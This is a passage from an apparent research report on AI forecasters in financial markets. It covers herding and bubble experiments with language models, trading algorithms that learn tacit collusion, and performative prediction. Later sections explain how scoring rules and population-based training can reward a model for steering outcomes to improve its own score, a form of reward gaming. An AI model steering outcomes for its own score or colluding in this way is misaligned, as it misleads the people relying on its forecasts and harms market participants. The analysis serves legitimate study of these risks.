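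If a classifier labels one dovish sentence hawkish in the example above, the score rises from 0.15 to 0.20. In a statement half as long, the same mistake would raise the score by 0.10. Machine readings of the Federal Reserve's shorter statements under Warsh may therefore be less reliable. If funds use different classifiers, their mistakes would partly cancel out, but if every fund uses the same one, they all make the same mistake together.

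Little is publicly known about how much money is traded on such scores. Shah, Paturi and Chava tested a strategy that bought American technology shares when the Federal Reserve sounded dovish and bet against them when it sounded hawkish. In their data, ending in 2022, the strategy earned more than holding the shares. But the test covered only technology shares, and a strategy that does well on past data may stop working once many traders adopt it.

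### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

The best-documented case of a shared model changing a market predates modern AI. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The formula calculates what an option should cost from the share's price and volatility, the interest rate and the time left before the option expires. *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003), examines how the formula changed the options market.

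When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year, its prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor. They bought options that cost less than the formula's price and sold those that cost more, which brought market prices closer to the formula's. Trading also became cheaper in those years, which would have helped to remove pricing errors whatever formula people used. So traders' use of the formula explains part of its improving accuracy, but perhaps not all of it.

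After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the formula again. Traders no longer believed its assumption that a fall of that size is almost impossible, and they have since charged more for options that protect against a steep fall. This case is only an analogy for AI forecasters. It counts partly against the fourth view, because a shared model made prices more orderly for over a decade, but it also shows how one large event can end a model's influence.

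### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

The theory behind the formula also contributed to the crash. In the 1980s, firms sold pension funds a strategy called portfolio insurance, which was supposed to limit their losses. As share prices fell, a computer calculated how much to sell, usually in futures, which are contracts to trade shares at a later date. The strategy relied on the prediction that there would always be buyers near the current price. That prediction was reasonable for one fund but not for many funds following the same rule.

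On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. According to the presidential commission that investigated the crash, portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion that day, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Other investors knew that the insurers would have to sell and tried to sell first.

The case has nearly all the steps of Danielsson's mechanism: a common method, similar positions, a shock and simultaneous selling. But the computers followed a fixed rule and made no forecasts, and the prediction behind the rule was self-defeating. Portfolio insurance also cannot fully explain the fall in share prices, which was steep even in countries where few investors used it. Danielsson sees a similar dynamic in August 2007, when investment funds using the same statistical strategies had to sell the same shares at the same time.

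### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by just under 1% within minutes, erasing about $136 billion in value. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

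Many observers blamed programs that scan news and trade automatically. This case is the closest of these to the machine reading of central bank statements, but people were also trading, and nobody has established what share of the selling came from machines. The technology was also much simpler than today's language models. A false report can move a market without any computers. Danielsson describes a hoax in 1814 in which a man in uniform brought news to Dover that Napoleon was dead, and prices in London rose. Computers make the reaction faster. The 2013 tweet did little lasting damage because anyone could soon check it, but a forecast about next year's interest rates would take much longer to refute.

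### Citrini's scenario and the AI investment boom

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario in which AI replaces so many office workers that unemployment passes 10% and share prices collapse. Citrini said it was not a prediction. On the next trading day, American share indices fell 1% to 2%, and shares in several companies named in the scenario, including DoorDash and American Express, fell more.

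The fall in the indices is weak evidence of Citrini's influence, because President Trump had announced new tariffs over the weekend. IBM, one of the largest losers, fell after Anthropic promoted its AI for modernising code written in an old programming language that many IBM customers use. The losses of the companies named in the scenario are harder to explain without it. The scenario is an example of a forecast about AI that moved prices, but people wrote it, not an AI.

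*AI and monetary policy* (Lane 2026) describes work by Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, in which optimism about AI can make itself come true. Investors who expect AI to be very profitable finance a surge of investment, and interest rates are high at first. As data centres and other capital become abundant, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save much of it. Their savings push interest rates down sharply, which makes the investment easier to finance. If investors lose confidence before then, funding stops and the boom ends in a self-fulfilling crash. Since either expectation can fulfil itself, a widely believed forecast could help decide which outcome occurs.

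In November 2025, 30% of the market contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a possible shock in the following 12 to 18 months, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). They mainly feared that a change of mood would cause large losses. The survey had 23 respondents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025), so 30% is about seven people. That same month, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that the AI boom lacked the warning signs of the dot-com bubble, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). Danielsson's main question is who lent the money. Shareholders' losses need not harm anyone else, but banks with large hidden loans to AI companies might have to cut their lending to everyone.

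### Do language models follow the crowd?

Researchers have no clean historical test of AI forecasters, so they have turned to experiments. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models. Both researchers work in the Federal Reserve system.

Eight participants take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100, with a starting price of 50. Each participant sees a private signal, white or blue, which is right 70% of the time. White suggests that the asset is worth 100 and blue suggests 0. Participants also see all earlier trades, and a computer updates the price after each one. Before learning their signal, participants state what they would do in either case, so the researchers can tell who would ignore it. Someone who buys regardless of the signal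 after most others have bought is herding.

In one version, everyone knows that the traders have useful signals. The price then reflects all earlier trades, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the computer sets the price as if traders probably had no information, so the price changes too little. After several purchases the asset is still cheap, and buying can be profitable even for a trader with an unfavorable signal.

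| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, first version | 5% | 0% |
| Herded, second version | 6% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee (2026) concluded that AI might make markets less prone to herding. But AI herded only five or six percentage points less often than the professionals, because the professionals rarely herded either. Much of the larger difference in the first two rows comes from people who chose not to trade or who traded against the market.

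The models also avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round, four of six participants had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, as if nobody had traded before. Correctly accounting for the earlier trades gives values of 96 and 83, so buying was right in both cases. When Hansen and Lee explained to the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A profit-seeking firm would probably give its models such instructions.

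The more basic problem is that every participant had a separate signal. If eight traders follow independent signals that are each wrong 30% of the time, all eight will be wrong about once in 15,000 rounds (0.3 to the power of eight). If they follow one shared signal with the same error rate, all eight will be wrong in 30% of rounds. Nobody copies anyone in either case. The experiment tests imitation, while Danielsson's concern is that firms will receive the same signal. Hansen and Lee say they did not study monoculture.

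In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of their study, Haoyang Liu raises the related objection that almost everything an AI model knows is public, so it is unclear what its private signal would be in a real market. He also points out that the human results date from before 2009. He suspects that the models may not have avoided herding by reasoning, because AI companies hire finance professionals to help train them, and these experts may have taught them not to herd. He nevertheless accepts that the experiments so far don't show AI increasing herding.

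### Mistakes that copies of a model share

Another part of the experiment gives more reason to worry about a monoculture. Hansen and Lee replaced the white and blue signals with red for good news and green for bad news, reversing the usual convention. Although the instructions clearly stated what each colour meant, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Llama 3 became too optimistic about green signals, while Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro mostly traded as before.

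If firms had used a mixture of these models, some would have sold while others bought, but if all of them had used Claude 3.5, the whole market would have traded in the wrong direction. A central bank could cause similar confusion by using a familiar phrase in a new sense. Claude 3.7 was the most advanced of the four models, which suggests that better models make fewer such mistakes.

Newer models still have these biases, though. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Cues with no bearing on the payoff, including pictures, changed the models' investment recommendations even though their probability estimates stayed close to correct. A firm that checked only a model's forecasts would miss the problem.

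### Markets in which forecasts set the price

Herding experiments leave out the feedback from a forecast to its outcome. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put this feedback at the centre. They recreated a 2008 experiment in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and the forecasts themselves determine the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

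The 3 is the average dividend that the asset pays each period, and 5% is the interest rate on cash. Participants know both numbers, so they can calculate that the asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. They don't know the formula for the price or how many others are taking part. They earn up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast, less for a larger error, and nothing if they are off by more than 7.

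Participants are rewarded for predicting what the others will forecast. If everyone keeps forecasting 80, the price is 79.05, so a forecast that is a third too high looks almost perfect and earns 1,276 points. If one participant instead values the asset correctly and forecasts 60, the price falls only to 75.87. The five who forecast 80 still earn 848 points each, while the one who forecast 60 earns nothing.

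The researchers tested 15 language models, first by putting six copies of the same model in each market. They counted it as a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

| Forecasters in the market | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 5 of 6 |
| Copies of o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B | All |
| Copies of Qwen3-32B | 40% |
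| Copies of any of the other ten models | None |
| Six different models | About half of 50 |

These results partly support and partly contradict the monoculture argument. Six copies of o3-mini always produced a bubble, as Danielsson would fear, but six copies of Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout, so their market was completely stable. Copies of one model usually made the outcome predictable. Variety among AI models does not guarantee stability. When Saxena and colleagues mixed six models, only two of which formed bubbles by themselves, bubbles became unpredictable, and in some markets one formed after 25 quiet periods.

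The more capable models contributed to these bubbles because they adapted. In another test, either one Gemini-3-Flash or one GPT-5 Mini joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash also tried to predict the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period but made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320 and made them smaller.

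In an earlier, more reassuring study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning and colleagues found that language models in a different asset market kept prices close to the asset's value. In both experiments, however, that value was much easier to calculate than the right price of a currency or a technology share. The models in *Machine Spirits* are also no longer the best available, and a market made up entirely of newer ones might settle at 60. But real markets will contain old and new models, as well as people, for a long time.

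### How AI investors behave in a run

*Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests the choice between running and staying more directly. It studies a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. One who stays gets a return that depends on how good the fund's investments are and how many others withdraw, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them. If the quality of the investments is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, staying earns 1.2 when nobody else withdraws but only 0.79 when all 29 others do. Withdrawing is then the better choice only for an investor who expects enough of the others to withdraw.

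The researchers first ran this game with 30 simple algorithms that learn by trial and error, a method already common in automated trading. The algorithms always ended up acting together, all withdrawing if the quality was below about 0.56 and all staying if it was higher.

Then Anand and colleagues changed the game so that the fund sometimes failed and paid nothing to those who stayed, while the average return remained the same. The algorithms now withdrew far too often, even from good funds. Suppose an algorithm has learned that staying is worth 1.6. After each round, it keeps 90% of its old estimate and adds 10% of the new payoff. Five failures in a row reduce the estimate to 0.94, just below the payoff of 1 for withdrawing. It then stays only in occasional random trials, so it has few chances to correct the estimate. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark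 that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 did not have this problem, because it calculated the average return. But when the outcome depended on what other copies did, 30 copies of it made different choices, despite identical instructions and a setting that minimises randomness. Some predicted that everyone would choose the best outcome for the group, while others planned for the worst outcome, and only some of the copies withdrew. This weakens the assumption that firms with the same model will necessarily act in the same way.

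The copies behaved more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's quality. Theory predicts this, because each investor can then use its own estimate to guess what the others know. Central banks could influence how AI traders coordinate by changing what they publish, but the experiment covers only one language model and one type of decision, which is too little evidence for deciding what to publish.

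### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Algorithms can also coordinate profitably without any panic. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) simulates markets in which several algorithms that learn by trial and error trade on better information than other participants have. A trader who uses such information aggressively moves the price, which reveals the information to others. The algorithms therefore all earn more if each one holds back. They learned to hold back without communicating or being told to cooperate.

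The researchers found two ways this can happen. In some markets, the algorithms learned to punish each other. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too much, the others traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. In markets with more random trading, the algorithms held back because of a flaw in their learning. After a few unlucky losses from aggressive trades, they avoided such trades permanently, similar to the withdrawals after bad luck in the ECB experiment. The flaw led to collusion only because all the algorithms shared it, so a monoculture could make this more likely too.

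Collusion is a separate risk from herding. Traders who herd ignore their own information and follow others, while algorithms that collude use their information but reveal less of it. The simulated algorithms are much simpler than the systems that large firms use, and there is no proof that real ones have learned to collude. If they did, regulators would find no messages or agreements between firms to use as evidence. Market prices would also reflect less of what traders know about inflation and growth, which would make them less useful to central banks.

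## Whether a forecast can be accurate about an outcome it changes

All four views of AI forecasters depend on what happens once people react to a forecast, and economists have argued about this for almost a century. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic forecasting is impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he was responding to a time when many of his contemporaries hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods.

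In the earlier example, a forecast of 4% led to inflation of 2.4%, which seems to support Morgenstern, but a forecast of 3.11% came true. His claim fails if the forecaster can always find such a self-consistent forecast.

### Why a self-consistent forecast usually exists

Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and an article by Herbert Simon from the same year proved that an accurate forecast exists even when the forecast changes the outcome, provided two conditions hold. The outcome must stay within fixed bounds, and it must respond continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading candidate from people who like to back a winner, or for the trailing one from people who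 sympathise with the underdog.

A drawing shows why the proof works. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting inflation up the side, both running from 0% to 7%. The diagonal, at 45 degrees, contains all the forecasts that come true. The bank's rule from the example gives a straight line:

inflation = 4 + 0.8 × (2 − forecast)

A forecast of 0% leads to inflation of 5.6%, which is above the diagonal, and a forecast of 7% leads to inflation of 0%, which is below it. The line between these two points has to cross the diagonal, which it does at 3.11%, where the forecast equals the outcome. Any unbroken curve across the square also has to touch the diagonal, because it starts on or above it at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once, such as inflation, growth and unemployment.

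Philosophers have disputed how much a theorem of this kind can prove about society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) offers what its subtitle calls a refutation of Simon. One objection is that Simon treated votes as a continuous quantity, although they come in whole numbers. This hardly matters in a large electorate, where one vote is a tiny fraction of the total.

A more serious limit comes from Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), which continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of trade under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. AI models draw on a great deal of data, so this result could apply to them. But it shows only that the problem can arise, and a forecast that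 misses by a tenth of a point would still be useful.

The proof also doesn't give a method for finding the self-consistent forecast. In the example, the staff can calculate 3.11% only because they know the bank offsets exactly 0.8 of the gap. If they thought it offset half, they would publish 3.33%, and inflation would be 2.93%.

### When the response jumps

Suppose that a committee leaves its rate alone if the inflation forecast is 3% or lower, and inflation then reaches 4%. If the forecast is above 3%, the committee raises its rate sharply, and inflation falls to 2%. In the drawing, the response is now two separate pieces, one entirely above the diagonal and one entirely below it, so any single number the staff publish will be wrong.

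Central banks usually change their rates in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, so their response always jumps, but the jumps are small. Burr and Willems's estimates imply that a quarter-point rise in Bank Rate lowers British prices by less than 0.1%. If inflation jumps by that much just where the curve would have crossed the diagonal, the best forecast misses by at most half the jump, and the error disappears when the bank rounds to one decimal place. Larger jumps come from all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether a government rescues a failing bank.

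A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast is for many infections, the government imposes social distancing and prevents them, but if the forecast is for few, the government does nothing and infections spread. Either forecast turns out to be wrong, but the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

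The central bank's staff could forecast 4% inflation if the committee holds interest rates and 2% if it raises them. Such a conditional forecast doesn't change the outcomes it predicts as long as it affects inflation only through the rate decision. But firms that read the 4% figure may raise their prices whatever the committee decides, which would change those outcomes.

### How a model's use changes its data

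In 2020 Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Carlos Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic built a theory of machine learning around this feedback. In their theory, called performative prediction, the data depend on which model people use, whereas textbook machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a developer chooses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers optimise a model and its use then changes the data.

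A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for those data, and ℓ for the loss, such as the squared forecast error, then

performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a developer can reduce the risk in two ways. One is to fit the model better to the existing data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The other is to use the model to make the data easier to predict, which they call steering.

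A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, only has to be the best one for its own data. In the inflation example, 3.11% is both stable and optimal, because its error is zero. The two can differ when the outcome is partly random. Suppose that an institute publishes the probability of a recession, and that gloomy forecasts make firms cut investment:

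probability of a recession = 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

The table gives the squared error of four forecasts, counting a recession as 1 and no recession as 0. The numbers follow a coin-tossing example in the 2020 paper.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a recession | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

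The forecast of 75% is self-consistent and stable. The forecast of 83% overstates the risk but has the smallest average error, because it makes a recession more likely and therefore easier to predict.

The 2020 paper sets an upper limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, and the limit shrinks as people react less to the model. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

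### Whether retraining finds the self-consistent forecast

Developers rarely know how people will react to a model, so they retrain it on recent data from time to time. The 2020 paper proves that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Sensitivity measures how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. Strong convexity measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best setting, and smoothness measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. If the model's only setting is the forecast itself and the loss is squared error, strong convexity and smoothness both equal 2, so their ratio is 1. Retraining then converges if a one-point change in the forecast changes inflation by less than one point.

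The simplest such model forecasts that inflation will be the same as last time. The table starts with a forecast of 4% and compares a bank that offsets 80% of the gap with one that overreacts and offsets 120%.

| Round | Forecast, bank offsets 0.8 | Inflation | Forecast, bank offsets 1.2 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 2.40% | 4.00% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 2.40% | 3.68% | 1.60% | 4.48% |
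| 3 | 3.68% | 2.66% | 4.48% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 3.48% | 1.02% | 5.17% |
| 5 | 3.48% | 2.82% | 5.17% | 0.19% |

Each round of retraining reduces the distance between the first bank's forecast and 3.11% by a fifth. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a self-consistent forecast exists, and for the second bank it is 2.91%, but each round increases the distance from it by a fifth. A self-fulfilling response gives a smoother path. If prices move halfway from 2% to the forecast, successive forecasts are 4%, 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% and so on towards 2%.

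Convergence may be too slow to help a central bank. Even with the first bank, the forecast takes about ten rounds to come within 0.1 points of 3.11%. At about a year per round, that would take ten years, and by then the committee would have new members and perhaps a new reaction function.

But real models learn from decades of data, which dampens the swings. If the model forecasts the average of all the outcomes since its first forecast, its forecasts with the overreacting bank are 4%, 1.6%, 3.04%, 2.94% and 2.92%, and they settle at 2.91%.

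*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can also converge when people react more strongly to the forecast, if their reactions affect only part of the data. If a fifth of the data is unresponsive, the limit on sensitivity in the example rises from 1 to 1.25, so retraining converges even with the overreacting bank. But the unresponsive data keep pulling the forecast towards them. If inflation in those data is 4%, the model stops changing at a forecast of 3.02%, which stays too high because actual inflation is 2.78%.

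### One forecast for a whole economy

The theory of performative prediction mostly concerns predictions about individuals. The main example in the 2020 paper is a lender that scores loan applicants, who respond by changing things that affect their scores, such as how many credit lines they have open. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in such cases many individual predictions together change the data, whereas in macroeconomics a single forecast about the whole economy does so.

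A central bank has a harder task than a lender, which can observe thousands of outcomes before it retrains its model. A central bank gets one inflation figure at a time, and when a model learns from finite data, the proof that retraining converges requires a large sample in every round. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but in an economy, the response to a forecast of 2% depends on whether the last few forecasts of 2% came true.

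Firms and workers also react to one another. A loan applicant can improve a credit score without thinking about other applicants, but a firm's best price depends on what its competitors charge. Because of this mutual dependence, several forecasts can be self-consistent.

### When several forecasts would come true

A bank run is the classic case. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw, and the actual probability becomes

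*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9)

| Published probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% |

The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, although depositors would much prefer 10%. If the newspaper retrains its AI on the frequency of runs that each forecast produces, the forecast will move to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above 60%. A small error in the starting forecast could therefore decide whether the bank survives.

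Training for accuracy can also systematically favour the bad outcome. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which people can pay to contribute to a common goal, such as containing an epidemic. If too few contribute, everyone risks a loss. A computer predicts who will contribute, and in the simplest version everyone believes it. Because they have to pay, people contribute only if they expect the group to be exactly one contributor short without them.

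Suppose that a group of ten needs five contributors. If the computer predicts seven, nobody pays because everyone expects enough contributions from the others, and if it predicts two, nobody pays because everyone thinks the goal is out of reach. In both cases, the retrained computer predicts that nobody will contribute, and that prediction stays accurate. If it first predicts four, the six people not predicted to contribute each believe that they are the missing fifth contributor, and all six pay. The retrained computer then predicts six contributors, so nobody pays in the next round. Only an initial prediction of exactly five leads to lasting success. Góis and colleagues prove that with random initial predictions, the probability of ending with no contributors approaches 100% as the group grows.

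In a further simulation by Góis and colleagues, 20 people in a network gradually lost trust in a computer that made mistakes. When the researchers trained a neural network to predict accurately, few people contributed unless the goal needed only 20% or 30% of them to contribute. When the researchers trained it to help groups succeed, more people contributed but the predictions were less accurate.

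The result depends on people responding very sharply, contributing only if they believe they are decisive. Firms and depositors probably react more gradually, as in the bank-run example, where retraining can lead to a good outcome. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, by Kakade and Foster, proves a more general but weaker result. It covers players who all act on the same public forecast, which a computer keeps calibrated, meaning roughly that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The forecasts are then frequently close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by acting differently alone. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium this is, so it could be one in which there is a bank run.

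Someone therefore has to choose among self-consistent forecasts on grounds other than accuracy. Góis and colleagues describe a philosophical debate over whether forecasters should aim only for stable, accurate predictions or also judge forecasts by their consequences. In their game, aiming only for stability and accuracy leads to the worst outcome, even though it looks neutral. A central bank is better placed than most forecasters to choose, because it has an official target. If inflation forecasts of 2% and 6% would each come true if published, a bank with a 2% target can publish the lower one without misleading anyone.

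### Accurate forecasts that tell people nothing

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon left open how a forecaster who doesn't know how the outcome responds to the forecast could find an accurate one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a computer can always find one, even if a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. One suitable algorithm records its past errors and, in each round, publishes a number at which the errors of similar past forecasts balance out. The computer then produces a finished forecaster by choosing at random among the rules it used in different rounds.

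The forecaster copes with jumps by choosing at random. For the committee that acts only on forecasts above 3%, the staff could toss a coin to choose between forecasting 3.0% and 3.1%. Inflation would be 4% after the first forecast and 2% after the second, or 3% on average. The average forecast, 3.05%, would be very close to average inflation, but each forecast would miss by about a percentage point.

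Perdomo uses a similar example to show that a forecast can pass every reasonable test of calibration and still be useless. In it, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it will be almost perfectly calibrated, but the event happens half of the time and the forecasts don't help predict when. The average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then have only a 1% chance of happening.

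The guarantee also requires far more data than a central bank has. Under Perdomo's formula, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the average error is at most about 7.9 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts, with 95% confidence. That limit is for the simplest test, whether forecasts are right on average. After 25 years of quarterly forecasts, it is 0.79, when the largest possible error is 1. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 25,000 forecasts. Actual errors would probably be much smaller than these worst-case limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

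Morgenstern was therefore wrong that accurate public forecasts are impossible in principle. But accuracy is a weaker reason to favor a forecast than either he or his critics assumed, since an accurate forecast may be uninformative or help cause a bad outcome.

### Why a good score can reward steering

Statisticians use proper scoring rules to encourage honest forecasts. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models.

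These rules stop rewarding honesty once forecasts change outcomes. In the recession example, a forecast of 83% had a lower expected squared error than the honest 75%. The effect is much worse in the bank-run example, where an honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected squared error of only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. The logarithmic score penalises certainty more heavily, but the best forecast under it is still about 97%, so a forecaster who cared only about either score would probably cause a run.

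Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. For a broad class of smooth, randomly drawn responses, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. With two possible outcomes and squared error, the dishonesty has a simple upper limit:

error of the best-scoring forecast ≤ largest slope of the response × distance of the forecast from 50%

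In the recession example, the slope is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is 33.3 points above 50%, so the limit is 6.7 points, which is exactly how much the forecast overstates the probability. Steering is a minor concern when the slope is small. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by only 0.02 points, the best-scoring forecast can't be wrong by more than one point.

They also simulated 948 random responses with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. These responses were arbitrary, so 0.10 is not an estimate of how large the distortion would be in a real economy.

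A better scoring rule helps only in simple cases. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but these rules make the rewards extremely uneven. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the true probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Density forecasts of inflation have many possible outcomes, so a central bank can't solve the problem this way. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the forecasting game and presents a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation, also for two outcomes.

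Conditional forecasts create a different incentive problem, because the bank can score only the forecast for the action the committee takes. Suppose a forecaster knows what inflation will be if the committee raises its rate but is unsure what it will be otherwise. The forecaster can frighten the committee into raising the rate by predicting 9% inflation without a rise, and then receive an excellent score for its other forecast.

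### Whether training teaches a model to steer

A scoring rule that rewards steering outcomes will produce a model that steers them only if the training procedure can respond to that reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a model behaves as though it were absent, and they built simple tests to find out when hidden incentives begin to affect a model's behavior.

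In one test, a model predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. A model that does this gives up some accuracy now for more accuracy later. Ordinary training, which adjusts the model to reduce its current error, almost never led to this behaviour.

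Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a model at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes their training settings. The models now often learned to make the bad prediction, even though they were still scored on accuracy. Copies that happened to make their own future easier to predict scored better, so the procedure kept them. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

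They found the same pattern in a simulated news service, where articles change what readers like and whether they come back. Population-based training made the service better at predicting clicks, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Only models above 60% accuracy showed this extra influence, which suggests that a model has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the incentive.

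Removing the selection step may not be enough. In another test, the model could accept a worse result now for a better one in the next round, and the researchers wanted it to ignore the future. A standard learning method without selection still failed in three of five runs. Moving the models between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service. A central bank couldn't use this remedy because it has only one economy.

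Other methods avoid rewarding influence. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training that ignores the forecast's own effect on the outcome leads to self-consistent forecasts rather than steering. Retraining does this because each round treats the latest data as given, so in the recession example it would lead to 75% rather than 83%. Oesterheld and colleagues found that a prediction market also produces nearly self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little influence. Neither method searches for the best self-consistent forecast, so either could still end at 90% in the bank-run example.

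### Whether central bank models have a reason to steer

The AI models that central banks are known to use for forecasting have no such incentive in their training. The ECB's forest, the Czech National Bank's forest and BISTRO all learn from past data. When a computer fits a forest to inflation in 2010, none of the forecasts it tries can change inflation in 2010, so a forecast can't score better by influencing the outcome. If a bank later retrains the model on data that its own forecasts have affected, the computer still treats those data as fixed. The model may then drift towards a self-consistent forecast, but the retraining doesn't reward it for making outcomes easier to predict.

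If staff chose between versions of a model according to their live results, this selection could create an incentive to steer inflation, playing the same role as population-based training. It would reward steering only if each version had a period in which policymakers or the public acted on its forecasts. Versions that only run in the background don't affect inflation, so selection can't reward them for influencing it.

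Even then, a central bank would probably have too few results to select for steering by accident. In the recession example, the steering forecast has an average squared error of 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the honest one. Individual errors vary so much that staff would need about 29,000 forecasts from each version to distinguish the two reliably. At one forecast a quarter, that would take more than 7,000 years. The difference would be easier to detect if the forecast had more influence on the outcome, but the bank would still have only a few dozen results to go by.

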